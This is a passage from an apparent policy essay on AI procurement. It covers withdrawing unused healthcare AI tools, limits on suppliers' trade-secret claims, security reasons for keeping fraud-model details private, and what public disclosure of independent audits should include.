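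A system can also deserve withdrawal even if it causes no harm. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that US health systems have dropped tools that patients ignored or that Epic's software made redundant. An expiry date makes withdrawal easier because someone has to argue for keeping the system. Yesil (2026), in *UK NHS Pauses Full Prostate AI Rollout*, reports that NICE, Britain's health guidance body, has proposed allowing five AI tools for prostate scans for only two years while hospitals gather evidence.

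### What to disclose only to auditors

Suppliers' objection that disclosure gives away trade secrets is mostly weak when applied to test results. Independent researchers found that the sepsis model had poor accuracy by comparing its scores with what happened to patients, and publishing that comparison doesn't reveal the model's formula. A buyer's contract should therefore guarantee the right to test the system and publish the results. Suppliers have a better case for withholding weights, licensed training data and the details of a new method.

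Security can justify more secrecy. If a bank published the exact rules of its fraud model, thieves could tailor their transactions to avoid triggering them. If it published instructions for making its chatbot reveal account details, customers would be at risk until the supplier fixed the fault. The bank can still warn customers about the fault at once and publish the details after the repair.

Too much detail can also hide what matters. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (Lui and Wang, 2026) suggests that the FDA's summaries can be technically detailed yet give readers few ways to assess a device, though it presents this as a hypothesis to test. A half-page notice that links to a buyer's report would suit most people better than one long document for everyone.

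The supplier can show an auditor the material it withholds from the public, much as the Court of Justice requires companies to give disputed trade secrets to an authority or court. But the public then has to trust an auditor it can't check, who may hesitate to report bad news if the supplier is paying. The supplier should publish the auditor's name, who paid for the audit, which version the auditor examined, what the supplier refused to show, and the conclusion in the auditor's own words.
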